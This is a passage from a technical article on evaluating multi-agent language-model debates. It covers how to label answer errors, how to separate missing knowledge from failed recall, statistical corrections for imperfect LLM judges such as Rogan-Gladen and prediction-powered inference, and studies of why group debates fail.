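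The other models show that such results can be hard to interpret, because a remedy can work even when the diagnosis is wrong. The same instruction helped InternVL3-8B, but that model wrote slightly more words for pictures than for text, so short answers can't explain its errors. Pixtral gained 65 points from the instruction, but it had done just as badly with plain text, so pictures weren't what kept it from reasoning.

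A change can also lower a model's score. GPT-5.2 scored 96.5% on the pictures but 68.2% when it had to copy out their text first. Three of the four models in the table did better from their own copies than from the original text, which suggests that the procedure changed more than how the models received the problem. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out other causes.

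The experiments were more informative than the labels. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors with text and 16.7% with pictures, which fits the idea that models skipped their working. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared text and pictures within the same model and question set.

Saxena and colleagues tried step-by-step instructions too. The larger models then correctly answered 43.5% of the questions they had previously lost to smaller ones. Many of the questions were multiple choice or yes-or-no, so some new answers would be right by luck. The researchers also didn't test a neutral change of wording for comparison, so the result doesn't establish that skipped reasoning caused 43.5% of the errors. The same instruction made the smaller model less accurate in 251 of 375 comparisons.

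### Missing facts and failed recall

"Knowledge gap" is the hardest label to confirm because it describes what a model lacks, which an answer alone can't show. The model may never have learned a fact, or it may have learned the fact but failed to produce it for a particular question. It may also produce the fact and then reason badly from it, but that error is easier to see.

Failed recall seems to be common. When asked directly, the two small models in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* could usually state the fact they had got wrong, so a rater who called all of those errors knowledge gaps would have mislabeled most of them. Evaluators can't use that result as a correction factor for other models, so they have to test their own agents.

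The platypus example shows how a set of questions could separate the two causes. The second column lists the answers to expect if agent A never learned that echidnas lay eggs, and the third lists the answers to expect if it learned the fact but doesn't recall it.

| Question to agent A | Fact missing | Recall failed |
|---|---|---|
| Which living mammals lay eggs? | The platypus | The platypus |
| How do echidnas reproduce? | They bear live young | They lay eggs |
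| Echidnas eat ants and termites. Which living mammals lay eggs? | The platypus | The platypus and the echidnas |
| Echidnas lay eggs. Which living mammals lay eggs? | The platypus and the echidnas | The platypus and the echidnas |

The third question is the most useful addition. It reminds the agent that echidnas exist but gives no information about their eggs. If the reminder corrects the answer, the agent probably already had the fact. Adding the fact itself can't distinguish between the two causes, because it should help in both cases.

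The wording of the direct question also matters. A model that tends to say yes will answer "Do echidnas lay eggs?" correctly every time it is asked, even if it doesn't know the answer. "How do echidnas reproduce?" is harder to guess. Evaluators who prefer yes-or-no questions should include some whose answer is no, such as "Do hedgehogs lay eggs?"

A wrong answer to the direct question doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, because the model might recognise it in a list of options or produce it when asked in another way. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues note more generally that a model's output gives only a partial view of what happens inside it. In practice, a "knowledge gap" means that the model didn't produce the fact in any of the evaluators' tests, so a report should describe those tests. Evaluators should also ask direct questions in a new conversation, because another agent may have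 supplied the fact during the debate.

The distinction affects what might fix the error. An agent that lacks a fact needs a source for it, such as a search tool or another agent, but one that failed to recall the fact might only need to list more candidates before answering. In a debate, another agent's mention of echidnas could remind it of the fact, and it could then check the claim against what it knows. An agent that never had the fact would have to trust the other agent. Debate therefore seems more likely to correct errors of recall, though none of these experiments tested this.

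### Labels that describe without explaining

Zhou and colleagues, however, take the reasonable view that error labels don't have to name causes, and describe their groups of error types as "not root-cause attributions". Their raters mark what the record shows, such as a failed tool call or repeated steps, and are not allowed to infer a particular error just because the final answer is wrong.

Descriptive labels are enough for many purposes. The label "the answer addresses a different question" is useful whether the agent misunderstood the question or ignored it. Evaluators can check whether such answers become less common after the agents exchange messages, even if the cause of each one is unknown. They can also use labels to find suspicious questions and decide which answers to follow up.

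Error labels should describe what raters can see. "False factual statement" would be more accurate than "knowledge gap" when nobody has tested whether the model knows the fact. "Missing element" is better than "omission", which can imply that the model knew the missing part. "Overgeneralisation" is safer, because a rater can often see the rule in the text and check whether the case is an exception.

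Descriptive labels still have to be reliable. If raters can't agree on whether an error is factual or a matter of reasoning, an apparent difference between two agents' errors may come from the raters. A labelling model's bias towards one error type distorts a comparison less if it is equal for every agent, but evaluators have to check that it is. If raters can't reliably tell two types apart, it is often safest to merge them into one group, such as "wrong fact or faulty reasoning", although this loses detail.

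Whether an error label names the real cause matters when evaluators use it to choose a remedy. Giving an agent a search tool because 40% of its errors are labelled "knowledge gap" assumes that missing facts caused those errors. To test this without investigating every answer, evaluators could take 50 answers with that label and 50 with other labels, add the relevant facts to all 100 questions, and compare the improvement with that from rerunning the questions without the facts. If accuracy rises by 60 points in the first group and 10 in the second, the label is a good guide to where facts will help, even if it is wrong about some of the answers. If both groups improve equally, the label gives no reason to prefer a search tool for the answers labelled as knowledge gaps.

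## Estimating accuracy and error shares over large question sets

After checking a sample, evaluators can total the verdicts and labels over the whole question set. Adding more questions reduces random error in these totals but not systematic error, such as that from a judge that grades too leniently.

Suppose an agent's true accuracy is 56.25%, but the judge's mistakes raise its expected score to 60%. With 100 questions, a 95% confidence interval around a score of 60% runs from about 50% to 70% and includes the true accuracy. With 10,000 questions, the interval narrows to 59% to 61% and excludes the true accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated this problem with 1,000 answers and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. At most levels of true accuracy, the ordinary interval around the judge's score almost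 never contained the true value.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let θ be the agent's true accuracy, p the share of answers that the judge marks correct, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. Some of the answers marked correct really are correct, and these make up θq₁ of all answers. The rest are wrong answers that the judge accepted, which make up (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). Adding the two gives

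p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(q₁ + q₀ − 1) + (1 − q₀), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If q₁ = 0.95, q₀ = 0.85 and p = 0.60, then θ = 0.45/0.80 = 0.5625.

The judge in this example overestimates an agent's accuracy when the true value is below 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05), or 75%, because it accepts more wrong answers than it rejects correct ones. At 75% the two kinds of mistake cancel, and above that the judge underestimates accuracy.

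Statisticians call the denominator, q₁ + q₀ − 1, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones. If the judge's error rates are the same for two agents, the gap between their raw scores is J times the gap between their true accuracies. For example, if J is 0.80, a true lead of ten percentage points appears as a lead of eight.

### When the error rates change during a debate

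Suppose the judge marks 60% of answers correct before a debate and 66% after it. The agents may not have improved if the judge's error rates also changed.

| | Before debate | After, same error rates | After, lower specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share marked correct (p) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Sensitivity (q₁) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity (q₀) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Corrected accuracy (θ) | 0.5625 | 0.6375 | 0.554 |

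If the judge's error rates stayed the same after the debate, accuracy rose by 7.5 points. If its specificity fell to 0.70, accuracy dropped by about 0.9 points, and the apparent gain came entirely from the judge accepting more wrong answers. An evaluator who measured the error rates only before the debate would report a 7.5-point gain in both cases. In the second case, that estimate is further from the true change than the uncorrected gain of 6 points.

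Specificity could fall during a debate if agents' wrong answers become vaguer, since the judges in Thakur and colleagues' study often failed to mark vague wrong answers as wrong. It could also fall if the wrong answers that survive several rounds are more convincing.

The best evidence of such shifts comes from software. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) studied 35 coding agents on 250 programming problems and used automated tests to determine whether each solution worked. Three language models judged the same solutions without seeing the test results or a correct solution. On the same problems, they accepted failed solutions from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. In one comparison, a new configuration of an agent had a solve rate 0.4 points lower than the old one, but two of the judges scored it 8.0 and 9.6 points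 higher.

When Li also corrected each new version's score with the judge's error rates on the previous version, the average error in the comparisons rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. The correction divides any change in the judge's behaviour by J. The judges' typical error rates imply a J of only about 0.2 to 0.4, so the correction magnified such changes roughly two and a half to five times. A judge with a reference answer should have a much higher J. Li compared different agents, not rounds of a debate, so the size of the effect may differ between rounds. But the same mechanism applies to any judge, and the only way to rule it out is to have people mark answers from each round.

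Judges' error rates can also differ between groups of questions. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimated judges' error rates on a full question set and used them to correct scores on easier subsets. Of 35 corrected scores, 30 were above 100%, which is impossible. Applying the full set's error rates to a subset can also produce a wrong score that looks plausible, which evaluators are less likely to notice.

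### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's score on the full set of answers without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People mark a random sample of the answers, and the evaluators subtract the human score on that sample from the judge's score on it. They then subtract this difference from the judge's score on the full set. For example, if the judge marks 60% of all answers correct, and on the sample it marks 61% correct while people mark 57%, the estimated accuracy is 60 − (61 − 57) = 56%.

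A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = people's score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the full set − judge's score on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and λ = 0 ignores the judge and uses only the human verdicts. The evaluators choose the λ that minimizes random error. For a poor judge, λ falls towards zero, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by a small J, which makes its estimates erratic.

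Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, even the basic method has less random error than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on human preferences between two chatbots' responses, with fairly weak judges and only 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, too wide to give much information. But by the usual formula, the human labels alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so these judges seem to have added nothing.

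The proof assumes that the calibration sample is a random part of the same set of answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it only requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets. Suppose the calibration sample comes from a stronger agent that is right 75% of the time. At that accuracy the example judge's mistakes cancel out, so its score on the sample matches the human score. Basic prediction-powered inference would then subtract nothing and leave the weaker agent's estimate at 60%, while Rogan-Gladen would still give 56.25%.

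That advantage disappears if the judge treats the two agents differently, as Li's judges did. For a debate, it is safer to use PPI++ with a random sample of answers from each agent in each round. If evaluators sample some groups more heavily than others, they need to weight the answers accordingly.

When human labels are very scarce, evaluators can also restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range while estimating accuracy. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) found that this reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. But their analysis of fixed error rates shows that if the assumed rates are wrong, the estimate stays biased however large the sample.

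### Confidence intervals that include calibration error

The error rates are estimates too, and their uncertainty belongs in the confidence interval. For the Rogan-Gladen correction, Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration sample. The square root is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. The method also includes a small adjustment for small samples. Grading more answers with the judge shrinks only the term with n and, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, can't remove the uncertainty in the calibration.

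The table applies these formulas to the example judge, with a calibration sample of 400 separate answers, of which 225 are correct. It assumes that every answer comes from a different question.

| Method | Expected estimate | Margin with 1,000 judged answers | Margin with 10,000 judged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 60% | ±3.0 points | ±1.0 |
| 400 human verdicts only | 56.25% | ±4.9 | ±4.9 |
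| Rogan-Gladen | 56.25% | ±5.2 | ±3.7 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 56.25% | ±4.3 | ±3.1 |
| PPI++ | 56.25% | ±3.5 | ±3.0 |

The raw score has the smallest margin of error but is the only biased estimate. With 1,000 judged answers, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a wider interval than one based on the 400 human verdicts alone.

Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the Rogan-Gladen correction can estimate accuracy less well than the human verdicts alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula implies that both must be above about 85% for the correction to do better, and higher still when the accuracy being estimated is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbots was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier set of comparisons. Judges with a clear reference answer often are, but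 evaluators should check before they rely on the correction.

### Resampling whole questions

These formulas treat answers as independent, but answers in a debate aren't. Evaluators can again use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole questions at random, each with all its answers from every round. For a corrected score, each repetition also has to redraw the questions in the calibration sample and recalculate the judge's error rates, the corrected accuracies and the differences between those accuracies. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If people marked answers to questions that are also in the main set, both samples should use the same draw, so that each question stays with its human verdicts.

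Keeping rounds together also makes the estimate of a change more precise. In the earlier transition table, 8% of answers went from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. With one agent and 1,000 questions, the standard error of this two-point gain is about 1.2 points if the evaluators pair each answer with its later version, and about 2.2 points if they treat the rounds as separate samples. Both figures assume perfect grading.

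The judge saves less human work when evaluators want to measure the difference between two versions of an agent. The two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so the measured difference depends on the few questions where their results differ, and a single grading mistake can hide a real difference or create a false one. In Li's coding experiment, adding the judge to 80 problems for which people knew both outcomes narrowed the interval for the difference by only 5%.

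In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, and his software does not apply a correction with fewer than 15 human labels. He also found that significance tests on raw judge scores can show differences that don't exist, even when the judge agrees closely with people. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), correction methods reduced false findings but missed more real effects than pooling human and model labels did, by as much as 60 percentage points in some cases. A corrected result that shows no significant gain from debate may therefore just mean that people labeled too few answers.

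### One calibration sample for several models

Measuring the judge's error rates on one model and using them for every agent can save money, but the results can be badly wrong, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. He used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. On biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table shows its estimated lead in percentage points.

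| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts already wrongly favoured Qwen, and applying Qwen's error rates to both models made the mistake two to three times larger. The intervals for both estimates that used shared rates excluded zero, so a reader would have taken the result as firm evidence for Qwen.

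Correcting both models' accuracies with the same judge error rates cancels the specificity terms, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). When J is between 0 and 1, this widens the gap but cannot fix a wrong sign. With Mistral Large as judge, J was 0.382 for Qwen, and applying that value to both models turns a raw difference of −12.7 into about −33.

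No correction can be relied on when a judge is this poor. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided the false certainty, but their intervals were too wide to be useful, running from −63.5 to +52.8 points for Mistral Large. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead about threefold. Fiedler ran PPI++ with two calibration sample sizes for each judge, and three of the four intervals excluded the true difference.

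The judges were this poor partly because they had no answer key. Their instructions, printed in Fiedler's appendix, gave them only the question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, so they had to work out each problem themselves and decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler then compared their verdicts with the correct answers. A judge could therefore be marked wrong for rejecting bad reasoning that happened to end in the right letter.

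A judge that only has to match a short answer to a reference should do much better, so these numbers don't show how large the errors would be in a debate graded that way. The mathematics is the same, though. With a J of 0.9, shared calibration would magnify a difference in error rates by only about 11%, but it would still leave the original bias in place.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, ΔJ. In biology, ΔJ was a clear warning sign. In mathematics, its interval included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a false lead of 5.7 to 8.9 points when the models were almost tied.

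ΔJ can be zero even when the judge's error rates differ between agents, because sensitivity and specificity can change in opposite directions. Suppose the example judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 for one agent, and 0.85 and 0.95 for another. J is 0.80 for both. If both agents are right 56.25% of the time, the judge marks 60% of the first agent's answers correct and 50% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates for the first agent gives 56.25% and 43.75%, a gap of 12.5 points between equally accurate agents. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, not just J.

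### Correcting the shares of error types

Errors in the verdicts carry over into the error labels. In the first example, the judge marks 400 of 1,000 answers wrong. About 562 answers are actually correct, and the judge rejects 5% of them, or about 28. So about 7% of the labels describe errors that don't exist, unless the labeller recognises that these answers are correct.

The problem gets worse as agents improve, because there are more correct answers to reject and fewer wrong ones. With the same judge and an agent that is right 90% of the time, about 35% of the rejected answers would be correct. In the first example, the judge also accepts about 66 wrong answers, which get no error label. If most of these are vague answers or omissions, the labels will understate how common those errors are.

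The labelling model also makes mistakes. Suppose human raters classify half of the wrong answers as knowledge gaps, 20% as misreadings and 30% as overgeneralisations. Each row of the table shows how the model labels wrong answers of one type.

| Type according to people | True share | Labelled knowledge gap | Labelled misreading | Labelled overgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | 50% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
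| Misreading | 20% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Overgeneralisation | 30% | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| **Observed share** | | **59%** | **16%** | **25%** |

The observed share of knowledge gaps is 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.59. The labeller overstates this share by nine points because it labels about a third of the other errors as knowledge gaps. Its Cohen's kappa with people is about 0.54, close to what Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-5.6-sol, so a labeller with fairly ordinary agreement can shift the main finding of an error analysis by this much.

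Lee, Zeng and colleagues extend the Rogan-Gladen correction to several categories. If **t** is the list of true shares, **o** the list of observed shares and **C** the matrix of labelling rates, with one column for each true type, then **o** = **Ct**. Inverting the matrix gives the correction:

**t** = **C**⁻¹**o**

In this example, the labeller uses "misreading" for 60% of misreadings and for 5% of each of the other two types. If y is the true share of misreadings, the observed share is 0.60y + 0.05(1 − y) = 0.16, so y = 0.20. Similarly, if z is the true share of overgeneralisations, 0.60z + 0.10(1 − z) = 0.25, so z = 0.30. The remaining 50% are knowledge gaps.

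The correction becomes unstable when the labeller applies a label at nearly the same rate to errors of that type and to other errors. In this example, the two rates differ by 0.50, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share of overgeneralisations changes the corrected share by two points. If the labeller used "overgeneralisation" for only 20% of real overgeneralisations and 10% of other errors, the same one-point error would change the corrected share by ten points. If the two rates were equal, the matrix would have no inverse, because the labels would give no information about how common overgeneralisations are.

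The shares of rare error types are hard to estimate even with a reasonable labeller. A calibration sample of 200 wrong answers would contain about 40 misreadings, so the estimated rate of 0.60 would have a margin of error of about 15 points. An estimate of 0.45 would give a corrected misreading share of 28%, while an estimate of 0.75 would give 16%. The correction can also produce negative shares.

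Lee, Zeng and colleagues' own simulation shows the trade-off. They used 1,000 items in six categories and 200 calibration items. The largest category contained 300 items. Its uncorrected estimate averaged 322 and its corrected estimate averaged 280, which is only slightly closer. The corrected estimate also varied more than three times as much between runs. The correction helped more in most of the other categories. They recommend merging rare categories or assuming some structure in the matrix, such as errors only between neighbouring grades.

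Prediction-powered inference estimates the share of each error type without inverting a confusion matrix. People label a random sample of the rejected answers. For each type, the evaluators take the automated labeller's share over all rejected answers and subtract the difference between its share and the people's share on the sample. If the labeller calls 16% of all rejected answers misreadings, and on the sample its share is 15% and the people's is 19%, the estimate is 20%. People can also choose "no model error", so the estimates correct for answers that the grading judge should have accepted. This method is probably better than matrix inversion for most debate studies.

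Both corrections estimate only the labels people would have given. If people also mistake failed recall for a knowledge gap, the corrected share will include that mistake.

### False transitions between rounds

Grading errors can also make an answer appear to switch between right and wrong. Suppose 1,000 answers don't change in correctness during a debate, and the example judge grades them before and after, making its mistakes independently each time. These are the expected results:

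| | Graded correct after | Graded incorrect after |
|---|---|---|
| **Graded correct before** | 517.5 | 82.5 |
| **Graded incorrect before** | 82.5 | 317.5 |

Based on the judge's verdicts, agents appear to lose about 14% of their correct answers and repair 21% of their wrong ones, although nothing changed. Those rates are close to the 10% and 20% in the earlier example, where the losses and repairs were real. The total score stays at 60%, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

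If specificity also fell from 0.85 to 0.70, the table would show about 138 repairs and 73 losses, so the agents would appear to have corrected nearly twice as many answers as they spoiled.

The simplest remedy is to grade each distinct answer to a question once and reuse the verdict whenever an agent repeats it. Since agents often keep their answers from one round to the next, this should remove many false transitions. It won't help when an agent rewords an answer. If it changes "the platypus and the spiny anteaters" to "the platypus and the echidnas", a judge that fails to match the synonyms will wrongly record a repair. Evaluators can reduce these errors by grouping equivalent answers before grading, or by having people check a sample of the apparent changes.

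If the mistakes in the two rounds are independent and the error rates are the same, the evaluators can also correct the table. Let P be the share of answers graded correct both times, and θ₁ and θ₂ the corrected accuracies before and after. The share that was truly correct both times is then

[P − (1 − q₀)² − (1 − q₀)J(θ₁ + θ₂)] / J²

In the example, this is (0.5175 − 0.0225 − 0.135)/0.64 = 0.5625, which equals the initial accuracy, so no correct answers were lost. But the formula divides by J squared, which magnifies random error more than the correction for a single round does. It also assumes independence, which is doubtful because a judge that misunderstands an answer once will often do so again. If the judge's mistakes were strongly repeated, the formula would remove too many transitions.

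A more dependable method is to have people mark both answers in a random sample of pairs, then apply prediction-powered inference to each cell of the table. This needs no assumption about how the judge's mistakes are related.

### What a study should report

Fiedler's checklist covers most of what readers need to judge a corrected accuracy figure. Adapted to individual answers in a debate, a report should include:

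- **Accuracy:** the raw and corrected figures for each agent and round, with the name of the correction method.
- **The calibration sample:** how many answers people marked, how the evaluators chose them, and whether any agents or rounds shared error rates.
- **The judge's errors:** the four counts that compare the judge's verdicts with people's, for each agent and round. Readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity and J from these.
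- **Uncertainty:** confidence intervals that include calibration error and treat the question as the unit, including an interval for the change between rounds.
- **Error labels:** raw and corrected numbers as well as shares, the table comparing the labeller with people, and how many rejected answers turned out to be correct. If debate fixes only misreadings, the share of knowledge gaps will rise even though their number stays the same.
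- **Transitions:** the full before-and-after table, and the same table for the answers that people marked.

If the error rates differ clearly between rounds, or J is low for any agent, the report should make a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result. Releasing the individual answers, verdicts and human marks would let other researchers try a different correction.

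## Separating individual mistakes from failures of the debate

Even perfectly graded and labelled initial answers can't fully explain a wrong group answer. Suppose two agents start with the correct answer, "the platypus and the echidnas", and agent A starts with "only the platypus". One of the correct agents then adopts A's answer, and the group votes two to one for "only the platypus". The agent that switched has no error label because its initial answer was correct. A's label may explain A's mistake, but not why the other agent switched.

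If all three agents had started with "only the platypus", their individual mistakes would be enough to explain the result. The debate would still have failed to correct them, but no agent would have offered a better answer to adopt. The decision step can also fail when most agents are right, for example if a debate judge picks A's answer anyway.

### How often the group starts out wrong

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* covers 7,300 runs on questions from subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. The groups had three to seven agents, all open-weight models, and most debates lasted five rounds or fewer. For the six question sets that didn't involve programming, the researchers compared the initial majority's answer with the group's final answer. The table shows percentages of all debates.

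| | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial majority correct** | 35.0 | 3.6 |
| **Initial majority wrong** | 20.7 | 40.6 |

About 92% of the wrong final answers (40.6 of 44.2) came from debates in which the initial majority was already wrong. In about 30% of the failures, a minority of agents started with the right answer and the group overrode them, so most failures seem to have started with no correct agent.

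Agents who start out correct but outnumbered prevail less often in larger groups. When only a minority of agents started out correct, the group ended up correct about 41% of the time with three agents and 12% with seven.

Some apparent recoveries are doubtful. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, the initial majority was right in 7% of debates, but the final answer was right in 63%. Almost none of these recoveries began with a correct minority, which is hard to believe for multiple-choice questions. Many first responses probably contained no readable answer, since half of the MedQA debates included at least one response without one. Leaving out MedQA changes the 92% figure by about one point.

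### Labels for whole debates

Of the 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers labelled the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. This excluded the clearest cases of individual error, in which all the agents immediately agreed on a wrong answer.

The labelling pipeline worked in stages:

1. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each failed debate on a "card" that described how each agent's answers changed and what went wrong in each round.
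2. It wrote three to eight short tags for the failure, each with evidence from the debate.
3. It assigned each tag to one of six parent categories that the researchers had chosen in advance, or left it unassigned.
4. The researchers and the models developed finer labels within each category. They grouped similar unassigned tags to find missing types and split up labels that had become too large.

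The final list has 26 finer labels, and a debate can have several. These are the parent categories:

| Parent category | Share of failed debates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction | 94.9% | Agents keep a wrong interpretation after someone corrects it |
| Consensus or decision | 83.4% | Agents agree without checking the answer |
| Coordination | 53.0% | A moderator makes a poor choice |
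| Tool or evidence use | 44.5% | Agents fail to find the evidence they need |
| Reasoning or task understanding | 43.3% | An agent misunderstands the question |
| Communication | 14.2% | Agents interpret the question differently |

The study concludes that failures of recovery and consensus matter more than isolated first-round mistakes. Leaving out the 332 one-round failures slightly favours this conclusion. If they were included and none had a recovery failure, the share of failed debates with a recovery failure would still be 86%.

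The conclusion is compatible with the finding that most failures began with a wrong majority. A group that starts out wrong and stays wrong has both made individual mistakes and failed to recover from them. The labels don't show which of these would be easier to prevent.

Counts of the finer labels depend heavily on the boundaries between them. "Sycophancy", which includes deferring to another agent or the majority, applied to one of 3,211 debates. "Social convergence without verification", a subtype of premature consensus that includes agreeing because others agree, applied to 1,053.

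### Human checks and direct labelling

Three people described what went wrong in a random sample of 200 failed debates without seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors they described, 98.1% fitted a parent category and 93.4% fitted a finer label. They then labelled the same debates using the taxonomy. Agreement between two raters was the number of labels both used divided by the number either used. It was 0.82 for parent categories and 0.73 for finer labels.

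The pipeline's labels matched the final human labels with a micro-F1 of 0.91 for parent categories and 0.84 for finer labels. F1 combines the share of the pipeline's labels that were correct with the share of the human labels that it found. Micro-F1 pools all the labels before calculating this, so common labels affect the score most.

These scores are good, but the baseline is high. If people used the parent categories as often as the pipeline did, assigning all of them except "communication" to every debate would score about 0.77. The people also knew that every debate in their sample had failed, and the pipeline had the same information, which may have biased both toward the same kinds of explanation.

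An appendix tests a simpler method, in which a model reads the whole debate and assigns the labels directly. Results varied widely between models and labels, and were especially weak for the finer labels. Models sometimes identified broad consensus or recovery failures, but had difficulty determining whether a later response had really repaired an earlier mistake. *AgenTracer* reports a similar weakness in multi-agent systems more generally, where reasoning models in most cases attributed failures correctly less than 10% of the time.

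The pipeline probably did better partly because it divided the work. Classifying one short tag with its evidence is easier than searching an entire debate for 26 types of failure. But the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The appendix reports a separate F1 for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one, whereas micro-F1 can be high even if a labeller misses most rare failures. It's also unclear from the appendix whether people or the pipeline produced its reference labels. The human checks therefore support the counts of broad categories better than the counts of rare, specific failures.

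### Labels that restate the outcome

To find out which problems distinguish failed debates, the researchers also labelled 500 debates that took several rounds and ended correctly, and compared them with failed debates from the same six question sets. The table shows the share of debates with each type of error.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
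| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tool or evidence use | 39% | 38% |

Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. The researchers conclude that successful groups make mistakes too, but recover from them.

That conclusion is partly true by definition. The taxonomy defines a recovery failure as failing to detect, repair or preserve the better-supported answer after an error or disagreement. One of its narrower labels, "failed recovery after disagreement", explicitly refers to the correct final answer. A debate can meet such a definition just by ending with the wrong answer.

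The comparison also used different instructions for the two groups. For successful debates, the labelling model didn't know the outcome and was allowed to answer that there were no errors. For failed debates, the prompt asked it to explain the failure. Communication errors appeared in 34.6% of successful debates and only 18.4% of failed ones, a difference the researchers attribute mainly to the instructions. The matching 35% figures for reasoning errors are therefore weak evidence that such errors are equally common in both groups.

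A separate, better-designed experiment in the study paired 152 correct debates with 152 incorrect ones on the same questions, and a model labelled all of them without seeing the outcome or the reference answer. For this test, the researchers redefined failed recovery as a disagreement that agents never resolve on its merits, for example because they follow the majority.

Under these conditions, 44% of debates had premature consensus and 45% had failed recovery, and each label appeared almost equally often in correct and incorrect debates. In the earlier comparison, premature consensus appeared in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones. Hiding the outcome may explain much of the change. Pairing debates by question also matters, because hard questions can cause both hasty agreement and wrong answers.

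Hiding the outcome prevents a labeller from treating a wrong final answer as proof that the discussion went badly. But a model with knowledge of the subject may still identify the right answer. A blind labeller can also see only how the group settled the disagreement, not whether it abandoned the correct answer. Evaluators can determine this by adding the grading judge's verdicts after labelling.

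### Measuring the process without error labels

Another way to avoid circular labels is to measure how agents behave. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses four measures that don't require the correct answer: whether agents change their answers for good reasons, whether they respond to one another, whether one agent dominates, and whether agreement develops gradually.

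For multiple-choice questions, the first measure, engagement, weights each answer change by a model's score for the agent's reasoning, adds up the weighted changes, and divides the total by the number of opportunities to change. Three agents in three rounds have six opportunities, two each. If two agents each change once, with reasoning scores of 0.9 and 0.6, engagement is 1.5/6, or 0.25.

On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, the average of the four measures correlated with a correct final answer at 0.52 to 0.57, while a language model's overall score of the debate correlated at 0.35 to 0.39. When the initial majority was wrong, groups with high process scores recovered in 74% of cases and groups with low scores in 40%.

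Part of that difference is automatic, because a group with a wrong majority usually has to change some answers to recover, and changing answers raises engagement. The same changes would be harmful if the majority had started out right. Accuracy also levelled off or fell at high values of several measures, so more engagement isn't always better.

### Other studies of failed debates

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li and colleagues analysed 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 to "collective delusion", in which agents reinforce one another's false assumptions. In another 17, the final step missed a correct answer. In the remaining 18, either agents conformed to a wrong consensus or the debate deteriorated over time.

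The 65% figure doesn't show how much harm the agents did by influencing each other, because agents that start with the same false belief might have kept it without any discussion. Comparing them with agents that reconsider their answers alone would separate shared ignorance from mutual reinforcement.

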